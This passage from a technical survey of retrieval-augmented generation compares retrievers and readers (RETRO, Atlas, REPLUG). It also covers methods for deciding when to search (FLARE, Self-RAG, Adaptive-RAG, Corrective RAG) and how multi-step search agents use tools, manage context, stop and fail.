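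Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, seven points more than RAG, even though Izacard and Grave left DPR unchanged and trained only the generator. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reading method, because they also replaced BART with T5 and gave it 100 passages, twice as many as RAG-Sequence. Going from 10 to 100 passages added about 3.5 points. In the overlap study by Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, Fusion-in-Decoder was barely ahead of RAG on repeated questions, but it scored 34.5% on questions with unseen answers, compared with 24.8% for RAG.

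Izacard and Grave planned to train the retriever and generator together later, but their results showed that a better reader could improve performance more than joint training had in RAG.

### Larger collections and frozen retrievers

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model designed to use retrieval for any text, including text that does not answer a question. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database, along with the text that followed them, and uses both to predict the next chunk. Extra layers inside the model, called chunked cross-attention, bring in the retrieved text.

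The database held up to 1.75 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than English Wikipedia. Guu and colleagues had re-encoded their whole collection every 500 training steps, which would be impractical at this scale, so Borgeaud and colleagues used a frozen BERT as the retriever. Freezing it also let them find the neighbours of every training chunk in advance and avoid searching during training, which was too slow.

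RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text better than models with 178 and 280 billion parameters on most test sets in the Pile, a varied collection of English text. Some of this gain came from copying. Test passages can overlap with the database, and Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO exploited such overlaps more than ordinary models did. On Natural Questions, RETRO scored 45.5%, above the 30.4% of a similar closed-book model but below Fusion-in-Decoder.

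To adopt RETRO, developers had to change a model's architecture and train the new parts. Borgeaud and colleagues reduced the training needed by adding the new layers to an existing model and training only those, which took 3% as many text sequences as the original pretraining. This method still required access to the model's weights.

### The best case for joint training

Another NeurIPS reviewer had objected that RAG's retriever and generator were trained together only in the last stage, after separate pretraining. Izacard and colleagues removed this limitation in Atlas, which combines a dense retriever with a Fusion-in-Decoder generator. They pretrained the two together to fill gaps in text using retrieved passages, and trained the retriever to rank passages by how probable the correct text became when the generator had each one.

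The largest Atlas model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions after 64 training examples. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6% with the same number of examples in its prompt.

Izacard and colleagues concluded from experiments with a 3-billion-parameter version that pretraining helped mainly by teaching the generator to use retrieved text. A model that first saw retrieved passages during its final training on 64 examples scored 9.0%. One pretrained with passages from a fixed retriever scored 39.9%, and training the retriever as well raised the score to between 40.9% and 45.0%, depending on the method. With 1,024 training examples, the fixed retriever did about as well as the trained ones.

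This result helps explain why joint training became less common. If training mainly has to teach the generator to use passages, a generator that can already use them needs much less special training. By 2022, very large language models could often use text in their prompts without any change to their weights.

### Frozen models and passages in the prompt

Another reason not to retrain the generator was the compute required. Fusion-in-Decoder had to train on many passages per question to work well. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (2022) describes this kind of training as prohibitively compute-intensive for huge models, which is why systems that read 100 or more documents usually had under a billion parameters. The paper proposes keeping a huge model frozen and condensing the retrieved documents to fit its input.

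Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, noted that fine-tuning BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took 72 graphics processors at $15,000 each, for a total of more than $1 million. Many of the best models were also available only through an API, a service that returns a model's output without giving access to its weights, so the joint training used in 2020 was impossible for them.

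REPLUG runs the frozen model once per retrieved document, with that document placed before the question. It then averages the next-token probabilities, weighting each document by its retrieval score, which is essentially the RAG-Token formula. Shi and colleagues chose this method because prompts at the time could hold only a few documents.

They also trained the retriever on feedback from a frozen language model, GPT-3 Curie. For each of 20 retrieved documents, they measured how probable the correct continuation of a text was when the model was given that document, then adjusted the retriever to favour the documents that made it most probable. As in joint training, the retriever learns from the generator, but the generator doesn't change.

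They tested REPLUG on Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, using 16 example questions in the prompt. On Natural Questions, it scored:

- 40.6% without retrieval
- 44.2% with ten documents pasted into one prompt, a result from earlier work
- 44.7% with REPLUG's averaging
- 45.5% with averaging and the trained retriever

Averaging gained only half a point over pasting and required ten runs of the model instead of one. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Once prompts could hold more text, there was little reason to keep averaging over documents.

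Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested an even simpler method. They put one retrieved passage in front of the text the model was continuing and changed nothing else. They wanted a method developers could easily adopt, because they thought RETRO's changes to the architecture and extra training had limited its use. The system used the last 32 tokens as its BM25 query and replaced the passage every four tokens.

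They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and retrieval reached 21.5, slightly better than the 22.0 that a version more than twice its size reached without retrieval. Across their five text collections, retrieval helped GPT-2 about as much as making the model two to three times larger. Retrieval lowered perplexity by 11% for the smallest LLaMA model they tested, but by only 3% for the largest.

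These methods let a developer combine almost any search engine with almost any language model. Tang and colleagues describe placing the passages in the prompt as the current default, and they use the 2020 system as the standard example of a pipeline that runs each step once. Researchers still study joint training, and Tang and colleagues cite RA-DIT, which trains both the retriever and the generator to work with passages in the prompt.

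The simpler design also lacks the 2020 model's posterior probabilities, which estimate how much each document contributed to each token. A model that reads all the passages in one prompt doesn't make a separate prediction for each passage that could be compared, so developers need other ways to find out which passage, if any, an answer came from.

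## How can a system decide whether to retrieve at all?

The 2020 model ran a search for every input, and most of the simpler systems that followed it did too. When the language model already holds the answer, the search wastes time and can make the answer worse.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) report ChatGPT's accuracy with and without retrieved passages. Retrieval raised accuracy from 29.3% to 50.8% on PopQA questions about subjects that few people look up on Wikipedia. It lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT knew far more of the answers, and from 70.1% to 54.7% on PubHealth, a set of health claims to judge true or false.

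Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found the same split within a single task. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, describe 500 people, places and things from real chat logs, with and without web search. Without search, 350 descriptions scored below 0.9 out of 1 for factual accuracy, and searching moved 154 of these into a higher band. The other 150 scored 0.9 or more, and searching moved 48 of them into a lower band.

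In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, took 0.35 seconds to answer a question from memory, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several rounds of searching. On SQuAD, whose questions need only one passage, forcing several rounds took nine times as long as one search and lowered F1 from 39.3 to 35.6. (F1 gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference.) On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the extra rounds took nine or ten times as long and changed F1 by at most half a point. Searching too little can lower F1 by more than searching too much. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, F1 was 22.8 with one search and 31.9 with several.

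In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed several rules for making this choice automatically.

### FLARE: low token probabilities

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, designed FLARE for long answers, where the question alone does not reveal every fact the system will need. FLARE begins with an ordinary search on the user's question and then writes one sentence at a time:

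1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved passages.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence and moves on.
3. If any token falls below the threshold, the system turns the draft into a search query.
4. It puts the new passages in front of the prompt, drops the old ones, and has the model write the sentence again.

Suppose the question is "Where did Joe Biden study?" and the threshold is 0.5. The model drafts a first sentence with these made-up probabilities:

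| Token | Joe | Biden | attended | the | University | of | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

The probability of "Pennsylvania" is below 0.5, so the system searches for "Joe Biden attended the University of". It leaves out the doubtful word because passages about the University of Pennsylvania could reinforce the mistake. (In a variant that worked about equally well, a second model writes a question aimed at the gap, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?") The new passages name the University of Delaware, and the model rewrites the sentence to match. It then drafts "He then studied law at Syracuse". The least likely token is "then", at 0.55, so the system keeps the sentence. The two sentences have taken three runs of the model and two searches, including the opening one.

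The rule can trigger unnecessary searches and can also miss errors. With a threshold of 0.6, "then" would have triggered a search, although only the wording was uncertain. If the model had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.9, FLARE would have kept the error.

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of two-hop questions. Exact match was 28.2% without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of the gain came from the choice of query. When the system searched before every sentence, it scored 48.8% using the upcoming sentence as the query and 39.0% using the previous one. Removing low-confidence words from the query added about two more points. Accuracy stopped improving once the system searched for about 60% of sentences, so it could skip the remaining searches without losing accuracy.

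Skipping searches mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?" A single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy dropped when it searched for more than half of the sentences. On two other tasks, short dialogue replies and open-ended explanations, FLARE did not improve results significantly. Like REPLUG, it needs access to the model's token probabilities.

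### Self-RAG: special tokens

Asai and colleagues trained a model to make the decision itself. They added special tokens to its vocabulary, which it writes in the middle of its answer:

| What the token judges | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Whether to retrieve before the next sentence | yes, no, continue with the passage in hand |
| Whether a passage is relevant | relevant, irrelevant |
| Whether the passage supports the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
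| How useful the whole answer is | 1 to 5 |

Ordinary training text contains no such tokens, so Asai and colleagues had to insert them. They first had GPT-4 make each kind of judgment on a sample of instructions and answers, producing between 4,000 and 20,000 labels per kind. They used these labels to train a "critic", a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose labels matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time on most kinds. The critic then went through 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers, sentence by sentence. Where it judged that a search would help, a retriever fetched passages, and the critic marked their relevance and how well they supported the sentence. Asai and colleagues inserted these passages and judgments into the answers.

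Finally, they trained the generator, another Llama 2 model, to predict this text token by token, except for the retrieved passages. It learned to write the judgments along with the answer, so it no longer needed the critic.

When the trained model calls for retrieval, it writes one candidate sentence for each passage, in parallel, and grades the candidates. The system ranks them by their probability plus a weighted sum of their grades. A developer can change how often the model searches without retraining it, by adjusting how probable the "yes" token must be to trigger a search. Searching less often reduced accuracy more on PopQA than on PubHealth.

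The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG scored 54.9% on PopQA and 72.4% on PubHealth. A Llama 2 model trained on the same 150,000 pairs, but without the special tokens or passages, scored 48.7% and 64.3% when given retrieved passages at test time. On TriviaQA, Self-RAG scored 66.4%, well below ChatGPT's score without retrieval.

The labels record GPT-4's judgment of whether web documents would help with an instruction, but nobody checked whether Llama 2 could have managed without them. The model therefore probably learned which kinds of request usually benefit from a search, rather than where its own memory has gaps.

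### Adaptive-RAG: a classifier

Jeong and colleagues left the generator unchanged and put a small classifier in front of it, a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The classifier uses the question to choose one of three routes: answer without searching, search once, or search in several rounds.

Adaptive-RAG created its classifier's training labels without human annotators. It ran all three routes (no search, one search and several searches) on 400 questions from each of six datasets and labelled each question with the simplest route that answered it correctly. If every route failed, it labelled questions from single-hop datasets "one search" and questions from multi-hop datasets "several". The labels depend on what a particular generator knows, so a classifier trained for one model may route questions badly for another.

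These are the average results over the six datasets with FLAN-T5-XL:

| Route | F1 | Time (one search = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.1 | 0.11 |
| One search for every question | 44.3 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 46.9 | 3.60 |
| Several searches for every question | 48.9 | 8.81 |
| Adaptive-RAG with a perfect classifier | 56.3 | 2.11 |

Adaptive-RAG came within two points of searching repeatedly for every question, in about 40% of the time. The last row shows how much better it could have done with a perfect classifier. The real classifier was right about 54.5% of the time. Of the questions that needed no search, it recognised only 31%, sending 47% to one search and 22% to several. Overall, it sent 38% of questions to the slowest route. Weighting the three routes' times by how often it chose each gives an average of 12 seconds per question, more than 10 of which come from the slowest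 route.

The "perfect" classifier's results somewhat overstate what is possible, because its labels are based on which route happened to succeed, including by lucky guesses. With GPT-3.5, which has more stored knowledge than FLAN-T5-XL, answering every question without retrieval scored slightly higher than retrieving once for every question (F1 of 48.6 against 47.0).

### Corrective RAG: grading the results

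Corrective RAG always searches its own collection and then decides whether the results are good enough to use. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained another small T5 model to score each retrieved document against the question, from −1 to 1. The scores trigger one of three actions:

- If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the documents, cuts them into strips of a few sentences and throws away the strips that score badly.
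- If every document scores below a lower threshold, it discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords and searches the web.
- In all other cases, it uses both the filtered documents and the web results.

With Llama 2 as the generator, this raised accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Average running time, excluding the searches, rose from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds per question. Unlike Self-RAG, the method doesn't require a specially trained generator. When Yan and colleagues ran Self-RAG's procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 model, it scored 29.0%, far below plain retrieval.

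The filtering seems to have helped more than the choice between actions. Removing any one of the three actions lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Passing on the documents unfiltered lowered it by 5.1 points, to slightly below plain retrieval.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reused the original grader with a different generator and found that the PopQA score rose from 51.4% to 54.4% in a single run. Adding a Wikipedia search for uncertain cases lowered the score to 53.2%.

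He also analysed which words drove the grader's scores in nine examples, and the grader seemed mostly to match names. It gave a low score to a correct document for "Who directed Titanic?", perhaps because its training questions rarely involved films. It rated 88% of the results for a set of science questions as uncertain. It approved documents most often for questions about a person's religion, but the system answered only 5% of those questions correctly. Apparently, the grader can approve a passage about the right person even if it lacks the answer.

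### Asking the model, or rewording the question

The rule that needs the least computation is to prompt the model to report whether it can answer the question, and to search if it outputs no. Tang and colleagues call this self-knowledge routing and warn that models' reports about their own knowledge are unreliable.

Rowen, another method, checks whether answers are consistent instead of relying on the model's own assessment of what it knows. It gets a first answer, then asks the question again in a paraphrase, in another language or to another model, and retrieves only if the answers disagree. This takes several extra model runs for every question, including the easy ones. Agreement also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. T5's outdated answer that James Brokenshire was secretary of state for Northern Ireland might well stay the same however the question was paraphrased.

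### What current models kept

These methods are now mostly of historical interest, since current models usually decide for themselves whether to retrieve. A model with a search tool writes a search request as part of its output, a program runs the search, and the model continues with the results. Jiang and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2023 by prompting GPT-3.5 to insert search commands into its answers. This scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for FLARE, and they found the queries unreliable because they could not train the model to write them. AI companies can train their own models to write search requests, sometimes with rewards that discourage needless searches.

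Self-RAG's main idea, training a model to call for retrieval in its own output, has lasted, although general-purpose tool calls have largely replaced its special tokens and separate critic. An agent can also do the work of Corrective RAG's grader by reading the results and searching again if they are poor. Adaptive-RAG's separate router remains an alternative that uses less compute, and researchers compared it directly with agents in 2026.

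### Do models know when they need to search?

FLARE and the self-knowledge check assume that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and a model that decides for itself must rely on something similar. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely are correct. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated when they choose between options in a suitable format. It also describes a finding that the mechanism a model uses to register whether a name is familiar seems to be separate from the ones that recall facts about it. If so, a familiar name could lead a model to answer without searching even when it lacks the fact it needs.

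A model's own choice to search is an imperfect signal of whether it needs to retrieve. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested commercial models with their vendors' own search tools. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions covered common knowledge, and half came from news articles published after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and chose "not enough information" on most of the rest, although it was right 38 out of 39 times when it searched.

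The two better models succeeded partly because of how the questions were worded. Over half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", and these two models searched on 98% or 99% of them. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini searched on 82% and Grok on 77%. The study is preliminary, with one run per question and prompts that differed between models. It also tested only extreme cases, and it is harder to judge whether to search for an old but obscure fact, which a model may or may not have memorised.

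Wu and colleagues' entity descriptions include more of these middling cases. They scored each model's factual accuracy when it never searched, always searched or decided for itself, and also calculated the score it would have had if someone had picked the better option for each item afterwards. The figures in brackets are the share of items on which the model searched:

| Model | Never | Always | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
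|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was deciding item by item. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the items, close to the ideal share, but gained nothing because it often chose the wrong items. The hindsight column is an unreachable standard because picking the better of two results after the fact also captures luck. The tool returned only short snippets from up to five pages, so these results may understate how much search can help a strong model.

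The open models' internal activations contained information about when to search that the models did not fully use. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's activations to predict whether it would do badly without a search, and for most models the classifier was more accurate than asking the model. When the classifier made the decision for GPT-OSS-120B, the share of items searched rose from 30% to 72%, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.76, matching the score from searching every time. For one Qwen3 model, the share of items searched fell from 95% to 68%, and the score fell by only 0.01.

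Predicting whether a search would help was much harder. The model's need for help depends on the model and the question, but the benefit of a search also depends on what it returns and how well the model uses the results. Rules based only on the model's confidence don't account for these last two factors.

Search can make models more likely to answer questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, eight of the nine models became less likely to decline to answer. Most of these drops were small, but the share of unanswerable questions that Hermes3-3B, a small open model, declined fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Overall, the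 average cost per correct response doubled, counting tokens and a charge for each search. A system that searches whenever its confidence is low will send many unanswerable questions to the search engine, where the model may find a passage that looks like an answer.

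## How does a model search in several steps?

A single search often fails on multi-hop questions, such as where the actor who plays Thoros of Myr was born. The Google Research post *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) gives the example "What are the specs of the server used in Project X?" Searching with this wording finds documents about Project X. If they mention only a server ID, the system needs a second search for that ID to find the specs.

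### The agent loop

A search agent repeats one cycle. The model receives its instructions, the question and everything that has happened so far, and writes either a request to use a tool or a final answer. A program called the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, write the input at turn t as

Cₜ = [I, x, y₀, O₀, …, yₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁]

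where I is the instructions and tool descriptions, x is the question, each y is something the model wrote, and each O is what the harness returned. For the Project X question, the loop might run like this (the documents are invented):

| Turn | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question doesn't name the server, so find its name first. | Search "Project X server" | Project plan: "Project X runs on SRV-2291." |
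| 2 | The plan gives an ID but no specs. Look up the ID. | Search "SRV-2291 specifications" | Snippet of the hardware inventory: "SRV-2291: 64 cores, …" |
| 3 | The snippet breaks off before the memory and storage. | Open the hardware inventory | "SRV-2291: 64 cores, 512 GB memory, 8 TB storage" |
| 4 | The ID matches and the entry is complete. | Stop and answer | "SRV-2291, with 64 cores, 512 GB of memory and 8 TB of storage" |

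The model wrote both queries, chose to open a document instead of searching a third time, and decided when to stop. The designer supplied the tools and instructions and set limits, such as the number of results per search and the number of turns.

Real traces have more dead ends. In one that Vuong and colleagues report, GPT-5.4 had to name the room that, according to a bestseller's introduction, got its author to start writing. The question gave only clues to the author's identity, such as being the oldest of three children and having worked as a reporter. The first search returned Louis Sachar, Kent Haruf and Norman Mailer. Betty Friedan appeared on the sixth turn, and two turns later the agent requested passages from seven documents to check her biography. It then searched for the introduction to *The Feminine Mystique* and found a quotation that broke off at "The New York Public". After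 one more search, it opened the document containing the quotation and found the answer, the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

### IRCoT: each sentence becomes a query

An early multi-step system, IRCoT, gave the model much less control. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, designed it as follows:

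1. BM25 fetches a few paragraphs, using the question as the query.
2. The model writes the next sentence of its reasoning, based on the question, the paragraphs and its earlier sentences.
3. That sentence becomes the next query, and the system adds the new paragraphs to the collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model has written eight sentences.
5. The model receives all the paragraphs, 15 at most, and answers the question afresh.

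One example in the IRCoT paper is the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, doesn't give the country. Once the model has written that a company called Mack Rides made the ride, the system can use that sentence to search for text about the company. With GPT-3 as the model, IRCoT's recall was 11 to 23 points higher than that of a single search.

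IRCoT runs several searches, but Tang and colleagues do not count it as agentic, because the designer fixed the sequence. The program searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information, and always uses that sentence as the query. The model influences the queries only through what it writes, and can end the loop only by giving an answer. On the Project X question, IRCoT might well run the same two searches as the agent in the table, but it could not open the inventory when the text broke off.

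### ReAct: reasoning alternates with tool calls

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model choose each action. They prompted PaLM with a few hand-written examples in which a thought, an action and a result alternate. For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three actions:

- *search* returns the first five sentences of the page with a given title, or suggests similar titles if there is no such page.
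- *lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the "find" command in a browser.
- *finish* ends the run with an answer.

The model decides which action to take, what to search for and when to finish, but the designer fixes the set of actions and the limit on steps. For multi-hop questions the limit was seven, because longer runs did not help. In one variant, if a run reached the limit without an answer, the system made 21 attempts to answer without retrieval and took the most common answer.

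Yao and colleagues made the search tool weaker than a standard retriever so that the model would have to find pages by reasoning. Current agents, including those Vuong and colleagues tested, have better tools but mostly keep the same loop.

### Search-o1: searching in the middle of a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and one missing fact can make the later steps wrong. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-o1* that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times on average when working on a hard science question. They instructed the model to write a search query between two special markers whenever it lacked a fact. When the harness detects the closing marker, it pauses the model and runs the search. In one example, the model has to count the carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction and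 searches for the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde, one of the compounds involved.

Long documents can disrupt the reasoning, so Search-o1 doesn't insert them directly. In a separate run, the same model reads the documents along with the query and the reasoning so far, and extracts what helps with the current step. The harness inserts only this extract, and the model resumes reasoning.

The model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop, while the designer requires every set of results to go through the condensing step. Condensing keeps the chain short, but if the extract omits a detail that matters later, the model has to search for it again.

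Search-o1 and the main ReAct experiments relied on instructions or examples in the prompt. Developers have since trained models to run the search loop, often with reinforcement learning.

### Deep research: dividing the work among agents

Deep-research systems answer broad questions that may take dozens of searches, and some split the work among several agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, describes a lead agent that plans the work and starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each subagent searches in its own context (the text the model can see), evaluates the results and reports its findings. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents or end the research, and a separate agent adds the citations.

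Dividing a search among subagents suits questions with independent parts. When asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided the job this way and found the answers, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed. This method would help little with the Project X question, because the system needs the server's ID before it can look up the specs.

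The lead agent decides how to divide the work, following guidelines in its prompt. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so the prompt now includes a recommendation to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents for complex research. Vague assignments also led to poorly divided work. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

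### The tools

What an agent can find depends partly on what its tools return:

| Tool | What the model provides | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Search box | A query | A ranked list of snippets |
| Open | A document's ID or address | The document, or a section of it |
| Find in page | An exact string | The matching lines of one document |
| Exact-text search over files | A command with a string or pattern | Every matching line in the corpus |
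| Hierarchy | A choice of branch or level | Smaller units, or more of the surrounding text |

A search tool may rank relevant documents too low, and a snippet may omit the sentence the model needs. Opening the document supplies that sentence but can add thousands of irrelevant tokens to the context. The Tongyi DeepResearch harness therefore has a separate model read the document and return only evidence and a summary. Vuong and colleagues' harness returns the passage that best matches a stated goal, together with the passage before it.

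Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, replaced the agent's search box with a command line. The agent can use grep, a standard program that prints every line containing a given string, and pass the output to a second grep to require another string. Searching for "SRV-2291" this way would find every mention of the server, with no index to build and no risk of a match ranking too low to be seen. However, the agent has to guess the exact wording, and the method can take up to an hour per question with large models, according to *GrepSeek* (2026).

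*A-RAG* (2026) describes tools that work at different levels of detail. Keyword search and dense retrieval return only matching sentences, and the agent then chooses which chunks to read in full and whether to read their neighbours. Other systems arrange the corpus as a hierarchy. Tang and colleagues describe MemWalker, which builds a tree of summaries. The model starts at the top and opens the branches that look promising.

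### Keeping a long search within the context limit

Everything a tool returns normally stays in the model's input, so a long search can exceed the context limit. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Each search returned five snippets of up to 512 tokens, so 30 searches could add nearly 77,000 tokens. Snippets filled 66% to 85% of the context, far more than the documents the agents opened did. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it reached the context limit.

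A harness can save space by returning less text in the first place. Vuong and colleagues' version returns the most relevant part of each passage and replaces any snippet the agent has already seen with a short note. Li and colleagues' command-line agent can also shorten its history in stages:

1. It cuts each tool result to 20,000 characters.
2. When the results together exceed 240,000 characters, it replaces all but those from the last 12 turns with short placeholders.
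3. If the context is still too long, the model summarises the older history, and the harness keeps only the latest 20,000 tokens word for word.

Anthropic's lead agent starts by saving its plan outside its context, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Its subagents keep their raw search results out of the lead agent's context.

Discarding old search results can help or hurt accuracy. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced all but the five latest results with placeholders and let the agent reopen any page it had seen. With a strong retriever, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on BrowseComp-Plus from 62.9% to 74.6%. The freed space let the agent make about 53 more tool calls per question. With BM25, accuracy rose by only 3 to 7 points because the context held less useful evidence to begin with.

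Strong models gained little from having old search results removed, or did worse. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus, and its score on GAIA, which uses the live web, fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a strong model can already ignore irrelevant results, so removing old ones mostly takes away evidence it would have used.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a limit, such as ReAct's seven steps or the 128 turns in Liu and Zhu's tests. A limit prevents endless searching but doesn't depend on what the agent has found, so most agents also let the model decide when to stop. Vuong and colleagues' harness leaves that decision entirely to the model, guided by the instructions.

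A more careful design adds a separate check on the evidence. Rashtchian and Juan's system drafts an answer, and a "Sufficient Context Agent" compares the draft and the retrieved text with the question. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions in hospital. The first search finds the medications and diet but nothing on allergies. The checker reports this and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events", and the next search finds the missing information. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a business research system that begins each step by stating what evidence would be enough.

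A checker can still be wrong, since it is also a language model. It can approve an incomplete answer or keep triggering searches for information that the corpus doesn't contain, so the system still needs a limit on the number of searches.

Liu and Zhu's results suggest that agents could often stop searching sooner. Human annotators had marked the relevant documents for each question, so Liu and Zhu could check what each search added. Between 77% and 94% of searches, depending on the agent, found no new evidence. They estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that stopping early would not have changed the answers.

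Wrong runs were about two to three times as long as correct ones. The extra searching was probably more a result of failure than a cause, because about half or more of the wrong runs never found a document that contained the answer. Stopping these runs earlier would save money, but the agent would need to search differently to get the answer right.

### How the loop fails

Yao and colleagues noticed that ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. The problem is rarer in newer agents. In Liu and Zhu's tests, the weakest agent, GPT-OSS-120B, followed a query with a nearly identical one 5% of the time, and the others did so at most 1.5% of the time. *QREF* (2026) defines failure more broadly, including vague queries and batches of near-duplicates, and reports at least one fault in 47% of the query batches from WebSailor, another search agent.

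Agents sometimes stop searching too early. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that had to find mutations in a particular gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. It ran one reasonable search, saw no direct match on the first page and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have tried synonyms or searched for the condition first. *LifeSearch* (2026) reports a different cause in recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They sometimes asked the user a follow-up question, but the test had no user to reply, so the run ended without a report.

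An agent can find good evidence and still forget part of the question. In the *LifeSearch* tests, some agents used current figures when the task had specified an earlier date. Liu and Zhu describe a question whose clues pointed to the US state of Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and explained away every clue that didn't fit. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another and found the right answer. On another question, Kimi searched broadly and didn't find the answer in 90 searches, while GLM found it in 19 turns by identifying one person and checking the other clues against him.

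Researchers disagree about how often failures come from the search itself. *SearchAuditor* (2026) attributes 22.8% of failures to evidence that the agent never found. Among the agents that searched most, it attributes more than half of failures to mishandled candidate answers or neglected conditions. Liu and Zhu found that in five of their six agents, 52% to 64% of wrong answers came from runs that never retrieved a document sufficient for the answer. The studies used different agents and classify errors differently. If an agent forgets a condition and therefore searches in the wrong place, Liu and Zhu count a retrieval failure, while an auditor looking for the original mistake could attribute the failure to the forgotten condition.

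## How are models trained to search?

A model that relies on prompts to search, as in ReAct and Search-o1, searches only as well as its general training allows. Developers can instead train it to imitate examples of searching, or let it search and reward good results. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early case, used both methods.

### WebGPT: imitation and human preferences

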